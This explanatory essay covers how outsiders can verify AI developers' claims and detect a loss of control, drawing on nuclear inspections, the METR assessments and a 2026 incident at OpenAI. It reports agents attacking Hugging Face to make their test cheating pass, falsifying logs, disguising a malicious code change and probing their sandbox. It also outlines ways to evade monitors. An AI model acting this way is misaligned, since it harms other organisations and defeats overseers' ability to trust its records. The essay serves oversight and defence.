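In the 1980s the IAEA inspected Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. The areas it inspected took up little more than a quarter of the site (Thorne, 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). Iraq ran a secret weapons programme for a decade, much of it in other buildings at the same centre. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, says the inspectors missed it because governments had given them the job of verifying what a country declared. When inspectors returned after the Gulf War of 1991, they quickly located most of the declared material, but the declaration contained no information about the rest of the programme.

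After the war, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far wider powers. The first team found wrecked buildings, stripped of equipment, and signs of burned records. At a second site, Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, inspectors noticed that the electricity supply was much too large for one. The site turned out to be a uranium enrichment plant.

The next team went to a military camp where Iraq had taken some of the equipment. Guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by the time they got in, the equipment was gone. Three days later they arrived without warning at another camp. While the team argued for admission, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through a rear exit. Colleagues caught up with it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with enrichment equipment. Iraq then declared almost 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never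 reported.

Baute recalls that even with these powers in place, Iraq tended to let inspectors interview only one spokesperson in each technical field until August 1995. That changed when Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the weapons programmes, left the country and Iraq expected him to talk. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in the countries that accept it.

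### The same rules in a data centre

An AI developer's log of the jobs it has run is the developer's own account, so inspectors need to collect their own samples. They can choose machines at random and copy the contents in person, or get the matching records from a company that the developer doesn't control. The case of the North Korean fuel rods shows why inspectors must choose the samples themselves. Even a large set of genuine transcripts is of limited use if nobody outside the company knows which ones are missing.

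Digital samples are also weaker evidence than physical ones such as plutonium, whose decay rate North Korea could not change. Anybody with the right password, including an AI agent, can change the date on a file, so an inspector needs a copy or fingerprint of the file that somebody outside the company has held since the day the file was made.

Inspectors also have to ask to see what the developer hasn't shown them, including test systems, outside testing firms and chips still listed in the accounts under a cancelled project. According to the employee who spoke to TIME, OpenAI's unmonitored tests ran outside its coding platform, so an inspector who saw only that platform would have left with a good impression.

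An inspector's right to return matters even when the developer is honest. An inspector who visited OpenAI on 6 July would have seen the company dealing properly with a captured server, but a second visit two days later could have shown that the repair had failed.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is based on the closest thing to routine inspection that leading AI developers have accepted. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company before it wrote the public one.

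None of the four could veto the public report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But the older arrangement was still in use in June, when METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and disclosed that the company's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post.

The companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that some interesting details were redacted without mention. METR sent each company a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to comments. Companies could also withdraw without public notice. METR held back some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment, and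 it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

METR published these limits itself and says the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". A reader who commented on its summary attributed the problem to the evaluator needing the relationship more than the company does, rather than to any single term. That is hard to dispute while participation is voluntary.

Like the IAEA in Iraq, METR also depended on those it inspected to declare what they had. It tested the models that each company presented as its most capable, and it relied heavily on the companies' descriptions of how they used them. If a team had been running a stronger model that managers didn't mention or didn't know about, METR could easily have missed it. The report is good evidence about the declared models but much weaker evidence that there were no others.

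### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the July attack was shorter and narrower than the earlier assessment. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reprints the opening of their report. The table compares the terms of both with the access that, according to The Decoder, METR wants for a full investigation.

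| | Frontier Risk Report | July investigation | METR's proposal for a full investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A window of about one month | Six days on site | Weeks or months |
| Scope | Risk of rogue deployments at four companies | Agents' behaviour, mostly from 7 to 13 July | The incident and its causes in training |
| Models | Each company's most capable internal models | Not the prototype mainly responsible | Every model involved |
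| Records | Non-public information from each company | About 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' reasoning | Complete transcripts or test environments, and searches of training data |
| Redaction | Companies could remove non-public information about themselves | OpenAI could redact; investigators disclosed any redaction important to their conclusions | Independent researchers lead the work or review it in depth |

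Even on these terms, the investigators established facts that Hugging Face could not have found in its own evidence. They counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents had discovered a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours. They then attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the test's scoring worked, so that their cheating would pass.

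That finding about motive is the best argument for inspection, because Hugging Face's records could show what the agents took, but only the agents' written reasoning could show why.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and the investigators depended on the company to pick out the relevant transcripts. They had planned two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice. The second version of their report still noted that the data was incomplete (METR, 2026). OpenAI supplied a more comprehensive set when they returned on 15 and 16 August, ten days before the company published its own account. If the investigators had stopped after the first visit, their report would have relied on a poorer sample, and outsiders would not have known how much was missing.

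Outside investigators could not run the main model. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype behind most of the rest, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a reasonable precaution after the model had attacked another company, but it meant that nobody from outside could repeat the test under slightly different conditions to see whether the model would stop or do something worse.

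With so little time, the investigators had to use AI to read the transcripts, and they mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. OpenAI covered the cost, which they estimated at about $400,000 at public prices. In one case, an agent in the attack had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description. The analysing model's summary did not plainly describe this as deceptive. The investigators had a second copy of the model review the case, and its review suggested that the first analysis might have been too harsh. They saw no sign that either copy had understated the deception on purpose, but a tendency to judge similar models leniently could distort thousands of summaries in the same direction. An inspector can reduce this risk by repeating the analysis with another developer's model and having people read a random sample of the original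 transcripts.

### When the agents have written the log

Agents had falsified parts of some of the records the investigators were reading. If an agent can influence a log's contents, an inspector gains little confirmation from reading ten times as much of the same log, since the false entries may all agree with one another.

Inspectors therefore first need to establish which program wrote each log and whether the agents could also write to it. At OpenAI, the agents altered some logs they could reach, but the transcripts came from a different source. Greenblatt reports that the investigators saw no successful change to that source between 7 and 13 July. Even an unaltered transcript can contain a false account of what a program did, so inspectors need to check important entries against a record kept elsewhere. Hugging Face's server logs provided such a record in July, but no outside record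 existed for activity that never left OpenAI's network.

### Was it independent?

Critics of the investigation pointed out that OpenAI had chosen the dates, limited the questions and kept the power to redact, and that it could refuse to invite the same investigators next time. The agents had taken over OpenAI's own systems again after 13 July, but the agreed scope excluded this, along with the causes of the behaviour, the safeguards and the company's response. Some critics thought the investigators should have publicly withdrawn once they realised how much they would miss, because OpenAI would get credit for an outside investigation without the scrutiny. Others wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have by law.

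The investigators describe their work as independent but brief. They took no payment from OpenAI, didn't see the company's report before it came out and didn't vouch for it. They listed what they couldn't examine. They also said OpenAI set an excellent precedent by sharing raw reasoning.

The critics are right about the report's scope, but they go too far in dismissing its findings. It describes 700 agents attacking another company and trying to tamper with logs, which reflects badly on OpenAI, and without it the public would have had only the company's version. The report is strong evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but it can't support any conclusion about how well OpenAI handled the incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that CrowdStrike and other outside advisers validated key findings, but OpenAI had engaged them itself. A regulator would have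 had to use legal powers to assess how well OpenAI handled the incident.

### Fingerprinting the traffic

Engineers and researchers have proposed equipment that would make inspectors less dependent on a developer's records. Most proposed it for treaties in which rival governments would limit AI development and want proof of each other's compliance. It could also be useful against agents that have escaped their developer's control, because they could not alter evidence held by an inspector even if they could rewrite the company's files.

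One proposal is a network tap, a device on the cables that connect a data centre with the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe how it could work without showing the inspector any of the developer's secrets:

1. The device calculates a hash of all the data passing through. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the data, and nobody can work backwards from it to the contents.
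2. Only the hashes go to the inspector. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the developer a copy of the same signal, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
3. The developer stores the original data.
4. Later the inspector picks some hashes and demands the data behind them. The developer delivers it to a secure facility, which checks that it matches the hashes and that declared work explains it.

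If such a tap had covered the data centre from which OpenAI's agents reached the internet, somebody outside the company would have had fingerprints of that traffic. The tap would not have raised an alarm by itself, because someone has to ask for the data and look at it.

Cankaya and colleagues have not yet validated the full design on hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other teams, however, have built similar filtering equipment that runs at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect the main cost of a demonstration device to be a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, with parts costing less. The design's largest gap is that a dishonest operator could hide information in a model's ordinary answers. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about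 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The design also assumes that data can leave the building only through the tapped cables, which somebody has to check in person.

Taps closer to the chips would reveal more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes devices that record random samples of everything going into and out of each server or chip, including the programs it runs. Tapping the connections between individual chips would be very difficult, so the practical options are a tap on each server or one further out that records less.

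### Running the work again

Inspectors can also test a developer's claims by repeating some of the computing. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a version for training runs, which scientists could use to check one another's results. The person doing the training divides the run into short segments and saves the model's state at the beginning and end of each, along with a list of the data used. A combined hash of these files goes on a public ledger. Once the hash is there, a random number that nobody could have known in advance determines which segments the checker will repeat. The checker restores the starting state, runs the same steps and measures how far the result is from the recorded one.

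This works only if events happen in the right order, because a developer that knew in advance which segments the inspector would choose could do those honestly and invent the rest.

Repeating a calculation doesn't always give exactly the same result, even when everybody is honest. Chips round numbers as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hawkeye* that a correct computation may therefore fail an exact comparison. If inspectors accept near matches instead, someone could cheat within the margin they allow.

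*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of this apparent randomness disappears when the inspector knows the chip type, the software versions and how many requests the chip was processing at once. When these three conditions matched, models gave identical results down to the last bit, apart from a few that used one kind of operation. Cankaya also wrote software that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so an inspector doesn't need to own the same hardware. The software has reproduced a complete pass through a small 36-layer model.

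This would add very little work for the developer, since most of the necessary information seldom changes and the number of simultaneous requests is a single figure to record each time. The rounding can also expose undeclared work, because secretly running an extra request alongside the declared ones may change the last digits of the declared results. But this signal fades with long inputs. In Cankaya's tests on the stage in which a model reads its input, the differences disappeared above about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

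An inspector can repeat declared work to check whether the developer described it correctly. This doesn't reveal undeclared jobs, so the inspector also needs a way to account for every chip.

### Chips that report on themselves

The third kind of equipment is meant to account for every chip. A chip could contain a secret key that nobody can extract, and use it to sign a report of what it was running. If anybody changed the report, the signature would no longer match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a stricter version, in which chips would run only the jobs that an inspector had approved and signed in advance.

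The 2025 study rated this stricter version as moderately feasible within two to five years. Inspectors might need substantial access to a developer's algorithms to know what they were approving, and it could be very difficult to make the system tamper-resistant on existing hardware. This version would probably be the most expensive of the three, because it may require new chips or secure add-ons, and some 20 million AI chips already exist without them. Both sides would also have to trust whoever made the secure parts. Cankaya and colleagues designed their tap to avoid that problem, citing a survey that found no single way to rule out sabotage by a highly capable manufacturer.

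Signed jobs would be a strong defence against agents that had quietly taken over a cancelled project's chips, if the agents couldn't get their own signatures. Requiring signatures would not have stopped the July attack, because OpenAI had approved the tests. The chips would have had valid signatures for them, and repeating the work would have confirmed that the models had produced those outputs.

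### How many checks are enough

No inspector can examine every job in a large data centre, but a random sample can be surprisingly small. Suppose that 1% of the workloads are undeclared. Each random check then has a 99% chance of missing them, and the chance that n checks all miss is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. For a 95% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

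The inspector needs 299 checks whether the data centre runs ten thousand workloads or ten million, so sampling suits very large sites. Re-running 299 equal segments out of 100,000 would take 0.3% of the original computing.

| Share undeclared | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.16% (1,000 accelerators at Colossus 2) | About 1,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
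| 1 in 23,500 | About 70,000 |

Satellites and electricity meters could not detect the thousand accelerators at Colossus 2, but an inspector would probably find them if the inspector made 1,900 random checks while the agents were using them.

The calculation works only if the inspector's sampling pool includes the undeclared workloads. They will not be on the developer's list of jobs, so sampling from that list would repeat the mistake made in Iraq. The inspector should instead sample from a full inventory of chips and times, for example by asking what chip 48,211 was doing at 3.40 on Tuesday morning and which approved job that work belonged to.

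If falsified records got past the inspector half the time, the number of checks needed would rise from 299 to 598. If rounding made one honest job in a thousand fail the comparison, 299 checks would produce at least one false accusation about 26% of the time, so exact matching is worth the effort. A clean result means that an undeclared share of 1% or more would probably have been found, not that the developer is 95% likely to have no undeclared work.

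Random checks are a poor way to find very rare events. The last row of the table gives the rate of intrusions in Anthropic's hacking tests. Anthropic found those intrusions with a targeted search. An inspector looking for break-ins should also use a targeted search, and use random checks for activity that nobody has thought to search for.

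## Weighing the signals and raising the alarm

Few outside observers can send in an inspector. Most will have two or three weak signals, such as an unusual cloud bill or a postponed launch, and must choose between calling the developer, going to a regulator, and waiting for more evidence. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so observers have to set their own.

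### Indications and warning

Intelligence services face a similar problem when they try to foresee an attack. They use a method called indications and warning, in which analysts list what an enemy would probably do before attacking, then watch for those actions. American analysts developed it after the Second World War to get early notice of missile launches and military build-ups.

Agreeing early on the list of warning signs avoids an argument later. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a meeting at which US military planners tried to define an unmistakable sign of coming war. Even though they weren't in a crisis, they were no closer to agreement after more than 90 minutes.

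Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapted the method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They use "indicator" for a behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, and "indication" for evidence that it has occurred. They chose seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing obedient
- manipulation of people or other AI systems
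- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as passwords or access to a network
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model competently pursues a goal that its developer did not intend
- drift, a gradual weakening of the model's good behaviour

Most of these indicators are easiest to see from inside the developer. The main exception is the acquisition of resources, because someone outside the developer may own them and notice the loss. An outsider therefore also needs indicators from other records, such as bills, chip rentals and public statements.

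The framework has six levels, each with its own evidence:

| Level | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications, even in research |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators in the same system, or behaviour that is becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
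| 4, severe | Widespread real incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that can operate outside their limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Failed control mechanisms, ineffective corrections and harm at scale; or a system that has successfully pursued its own goals, with effects spreading through critical infrastructure |

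The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) separates Level 3 from Level 4 by whether people can still reverse the situation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale, and that events may move faster than people can respond. An observer therefore has to do most of the useful work at Levels 2 and 3. The framework doesn't prescribe specific actions for any level.

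The levels had their first serious test in the summer of 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rated the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI as Level 2. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where two indicators in one system are enough for Level 3, because the institute identified three in the AISI case (unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation). The institute could reply that all the incidents began in tests, but it also wrote that the behaviours "manifested in deployment, not just in testing".

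Level 4 mentions three indicators in one case, but the wording doesn't make clear whether they are enough without widespread incidents and measurable harm. Level 3 fits best because staff could stop the agents. If readers can disagree with the framework's publisher by a whole level, two regulators could easily disagree too. Before relying on any set of levels, an observer should ask several analysts to rate the same past incidents separately and compare their answers.

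The levels also describe AI systems in general, but an observer deciding whether to telephone a particular developer needs to estimate how likely it is that this developer has lost control.

### Combining weak signals

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with odds, where a probability of 1% becomes odds of 1 to 99. *Theorem for Prediction*, an article from the CIA, defines three quantities, which fit together like this:

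R = P × L

P is the prior odds, before the new evidence, and R is the revised odds. L is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the observation is if control has been lost than if it has not. If half of the developers that had lost control had a cloud bill they couldn't explain, and a tenth of the others did too, the likelihood ratio would be 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5.

With a prior of 1% and three independent signals of that strength:

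revised odds = 1/99 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125/99

probability = 125 ÷ (125 + 99) ≈ 56%

The same calculation is badly wrong if all three signals have one ordinary cause. Criminals who break into a developer's cloud account might run up the bill, cause strange network traffic and prompt the developer to hire a forensic firm. An observer who sees one of these signals should then expect the other two, so they add little. The evidence is worth about as much as one signal:

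revised odds = 1/99 × 5 = 5/99

probability = 5 ÷ (5 + 99) ≈ 5%

Even a small chance that the signals share a cause greatly weakens the combined evidence. Suppose each signal still appears at 10% of the developers that are in control, but 2% of those developers have suffered a cyberattack that produces all three. All three would then appear together at about 2.05% of them, compared with 0.1% if the signals were independent. The combined likelihood ratio falls from 125 to about 6, and the probability that the developer has lost control falls from 56% to 6%. An observer should therefore check whether a single event could explain all the signals before multiplying their likelihood ratios. Two newspaper reports may come from the same source, but a victim's server log and an electricity reading probably don't.

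A shared cause matters in a different way when an observer is judging how serious a problem is. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tried out eight criteria on ten incidents. It recommends assessing incidents with the same root cause together, because each may be too small to trigger a response by itself. EU rules already require this of financial companies. The message board, the network scan and the captured server at OpenAI all involved the same package server. Anyone who had grouped them would have seen that the weakness was serious and persistent, but they shouldn't count as three independent pieces of evidence that OpenAI had lost control.

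The prior is also uncertain. The Strategist's *Warning and decision* points out that analysts who assess the risk of war have no ready actuarial model of the kind insurers use to price accidents. Observers of AI developers don't have one either. Three independent signals raise a prior of 0.1% to 11%, and a prior of 10% to 93%. An observer should calculate the result for several priors and see whether the decision changes.

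The Institute for Security and Technology found three conditions in all the summer's incidents: some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was a route to the internet. Running hacking tests under those conditions justifies a higher prior that a developer has lost control of its systems.

*Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, another CIA article, proposes testing the method on past crises, using only the evidence available before anyone knew the outcome. For July 2026, an observer might have started with a 1% chance that OpenAI had lost control:

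| Public evidence | Assumed likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Senior safety staff leave | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| 16 July: Hugging Face reports an attack by unidentified agents that seem to use a security-research framework | 3 | 3.5% |
| 20 July: OpenAI says a model kept looking for ways out of its sandbox | 10 | 27% |

These ratios are guesses, and people who know the outcome tend to set them too high. Still, they show that by the day before OpenAI's announcement, an observer could reasonably have reached a probability far above 1%, though well short of proof.

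CIA analysts who used the method had doubts about it. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* acknowledges many limitations and describes the results for the Middle East, one of its most complex subjects, as less satisfying than the others. The calculation can't make a guessed ratio accurate, but it requires analysts to write their guesses down, so two people who reach different answers can find which number they disagree about.

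### Counting false alarms

Suppose an office watches ten developers, checks twenty indicators for each of them every week, and sets the thresholds so that each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm:

10 × 20 × 52 × 0.01 = 104 false alarms a year

If each takes two working days to investigate, the office needs 208 days, or nearly a full year of one analyst's time.

It could wait until several indicators go off at the same developer in the same week. The next table assumes that the checks are independent and that each indicator has a 5% chance of going off in a week when control has been lost, which again gives a likelihood ratio of 5.

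| Indicators required | False alarms a year | Chance of noticing a real loss of control in a given week |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 95 | 64% |
| At least two | 9 | 26% |
| At least three | About one every two years | 8% |

(The first row gives 95 instead of 104 because two alarms at one developer in the same week count once.)

Requiring three indicators almost eliminates false alarms, but the office would miss a real loss of control in about 12 weeks out of 13. The stricter rules would produce more false alarms than the table shows, because a product launch or cyberattack can set off several indicators together.

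It is better to give every alarm a quick look and investigate further only when a second indicator goes off. Spending an hour on each of the 104 alarms takes 13 eight-hour days, and nine full investigations take another 18, for a total of 31 days instead of 208. The quick look has to be good enough to catch serious cases that set off only one indicator, such as a victim whose logs contain stolen passwords.

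Gomez and colleagues suggest a further way to limit false alarms when some harm is always present. Banks expect some fraud, so they respond when losses rise abnormally, not every time somebody steals a card number. Similarly, some customers will complain about disobedient AI agents every week, so a sudden change in the number or seriousness of complaints deserves more attention than the fact that there are some.

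### Ruling out ordinary explanations

Signals that suggest a loss of control can have several other explanations. The most useful observations are those that one explanation predicts and another doesn't.

| Ordinary explanation | Signals it can produce | Observation that would separate it from loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Outside hackers | Strange traffic, cancelled passwords, a newly hired forensic firm | The activity continues after the developer pauses its own agents, or the victim receives a ransom demand |
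| Approved hacking test | Scans and attempted break-ins | The owner of every target agreed to the test beforehand |
| Product launch | More chips, new servers, long working hours | The product appears, and a named manager can match the extra chips to it |
| Lawsuit | Money set aside for claims, silent staff, edited web pages | A court file exists, and its dates and subject fit the changes |
| Merger or share sale | Departures, new lawyers, a security review | An announcement or official filing follows, and the technical records stay normal |

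Pausing the agents is a particularly informative test. If attacks on a victim stop within minutes of the developer's pause and resume when the agents do, an unrelated criminal probably isn't responsible. If the attacks continue during the pause, the developer's model is a less likely source but can't be ruled out, because a copy could be running on someone else's machines.

An ordinary explanation can also be true but incomplete. OpenAI was reorganising its safety staff in July 2026 while its agents were attacking other companies. An observer should set aside the signals that the reorganisation explains and recalculate with the rest. Similarly, a lawsuit may explain why staff have stopped talking, but the observer should still count evidence that the company's servers are trying stolen passwords.

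*Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter from a book on intelligence analysis, warns that constructing a detailed scenario makes it seem more probable. An analyst who has spent a week describing how agents might have escaped should also write an equally detailed account of a more mundane explanation, such as a botched product launch, or ask a colleague to write one.

Mistaking the cause can lead to the wrong response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises in which current and former US officials and researchers played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. Players thought that if rogue AI agents were responsible, the United States would need China's rapid help to lock down networks. Those who suspected that China was responsible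 wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, which a government can't easily do while seeking China's help.

The players also looked for "no-regret" steps that would be useful whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Similarly, a smaller victim can replace stolen passwords and disconnect an infected server before knowing whether the intruder is a criminal or an AI agent that its developer no longer controls.

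### When nothing shows

An absence of signals can reduce suspicion, but often by very little. The likelihood ratio for a missing signal is:

(1 − chance of the signal if control has been lost) ÷ (1 − chance of the signal if it has not)

Suppose a signal appears at 50% of developers that have lost control and 10% of the others. The likelihood ratio for its absence is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, so its absence lowers a 1% probability of lost control to 0.56%. But if managers are hiding the problem, or agents are deleting records, the signal may appear at only 15% of developers that have lost control. The ratio is then 0.85 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.94, and the probability hardly changes. An observer would have to find ten such signals missing to lower the probability as much as one missing signal would if nobody were hiding anything.

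Some instruments would give the same reading whether or not a developer had lost control of its systems. Electricity demand at Colossus 2, for example, looks normal with or without a thousand diverted accelerators, so a normal reading there has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1.

A loss of control is also easier to hide when the developer's staff or its AI systems know which signals outsiders check. If a cloud provider announces that it examines every rental above 500 accelerators, a manager or an AI agent can rent 490. An oversight body can publish its general method so that the public can judge whether it is fair, while keeping the exact thresholds confidential.

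The absence of something is more informative when the observer had good reason to expect it. If a security team has replied to every bug report within a day for two years and then ignores three in a week, the silence is itself a signal.

### After a suspicion

Evidence may vanish within days, so a victim should preserve it first unless an attack is still doing damage. In that case, cutting off the intruder's access shouldn't wait for a complete copy. Before wiping an affected machine, the victim should copy its logs and memory, record the time of each copy, and keep the copies on storage that isn't connected to the network. Giving an outside lawyer a hash of each file will let the victim prove later that nobody has changed it. The victim should also ask its cloud and network providers to suspend automatic deletion, since their records may cover machines that the victim can't see.

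The next step is to look for other victims. The most useful details to compare are server names, account names, network addresses and the times of each intrusion, as they were when Hugging Face and OpenAI connected their investigations. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Hugging Face was an unusual target because it uses AI in its defences, and asks who else was affected. Organisations with weaker defences may have the same server name in their logs without knowing that it matters. Companies that don't want to share such details with competitors can send them to a national cybersecurity agency, which can look for matches without revealing who supplied them.

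The observer then has to contact the developer. Agents may control staff email, so it is safer to use a separate channel, one that doesn't depend on the systems under suspicion. A regulator could keep a list of mobile numbers for the heads of security and research, the chief lawyer and one board member, collected in person at an earlier meeting. A phone number at the bottom of a suspicious email isn't a separate channel, because whoever wrote the email chose the number.

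A familiar voice isn't proof of identity either, since software can imitate voices. The regulator can hang up and call back on the number it already has, or ask for a code word agreed face to face. In a serious case, it can send someone to the developer's office. It should speak to at least two people separately, because the first may be mistaken or involved in a cover-up. For similar reasons, players in the RAND exercises wanted secure communications and backup systems in place before a crisis. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write clear escalation procedures and practise them regularly. An exercise would quickly show whether anyone answers the contact numbers at weekends.

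The regulator would do better to ask the developer for records than for conclusions. It could, for example, ask the developer to search every test environment for a particular server name and send the results by six o'clock.

Whom an observer should tell first depends on what is probably happening inside the developer. If the company probably doesn't know about the problem, its security team should hear at once, because it can stop the agents faster than anybody else. If managers may be hiding the problem, an early warning would give them time to destroy records, so a regulator or attorney general who can demand that they keep those records should hear first. If the records are unreliable, the observer should also tell the company's cloud provider, which can check which machines are running and switch them off. Other possible victims should get the technical details in every case. California's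 emergency office doesn't have to review reports from the public, so an observer there should also tell the attorney general.

A foreign victim also has to consider governments. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's February 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that escalation has to come early enough for countries to contain an incident together. Under the criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested, a developer's loss of control triggers immediate escalation even if nobody has confirmed any harm.

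Once responders take over, they need to know whether the agents are working against them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidental from adversarial loss of control. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, because breaking the connection stops the trouble. An adversarial system may adapt to each measure, so responders need progressively stronger ones. He also warns against restoring systems too early, since hidden copies could restart. An observer who suspects an adversarial system should avoid announcing the shutdown over any channel the agents can read.

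### A false alarm or a late one

Each possible response has a cost if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, and waiting has a cost if it turns out to be right. Acting is worthwhile when:

probability of loss of control > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + loss that acting now would prevent)

In the table, prompt action would prevent a loss of $10 million. All the costs are invented except the price of suspending the accelerators, which is based on an assumed rate of $3 an hour each.

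| Action | Cost if the suspicion is wrong | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Private telephone call | $1,000 | 0.01% |
| Suspending 1,000 rented accelerators for a day | $72,000 | 0.7% |
| Publicly naming the developer | $5 million | 33% |
| Shutting down a large data centre for a day | $20 million | 67% |

A single signal gives a 5% probability of lost control, which justifies the call and the suspension but not a public accusation. Three independent signals raise the probability to 56%, which would justify naming the developer but not closing the data centre. The 27% in the replay of July 2026 was more than enough to justify a call to OpenAI. The minimum probability for each action falls as the possible damage rises. With $1 billion at stake, closing the data centre makes sense at about 2%.

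Some of the harm from false alarms is hard to measure in dollars. A false public accusation can lower a company's share price, give short sellers a profit and lead a government to blame the wrong country. Players in two of the RAND exercises worried about public panic. The office with 104 false alarms a year would make about ten mistaken calls to each developer if it telephoned every time, and developers might eventually stop treating its calls as urgent. That is another reason to check each alarm briefly before calling.

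Delay is harder to see, because nobody announces when a warning would have been useful. Intelligence agencies have learned about it from their failures. Batchelder, in *Combating Surprise*, quotes an official review of the analysis before the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, which called it "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong". *Strategic Warning*, another article from the CIA, argues that analysts surprised by an attack tend to blame slow reporting just before it, although they could have judged the attack probable much earlier from the information they already had. Waiting may do even more harm with AI. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

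The victim of an attack can publish the technical traces, such as server names and addresses, without saying who it thinks is responsible. This is a useful option between a private call and a public accusation. Other companies can still search their logs for the traces, and nobody has been falsely accused if the suspicion about the developer is wrong. The victim may have to withhold some details until it has fixed the vulnerability.
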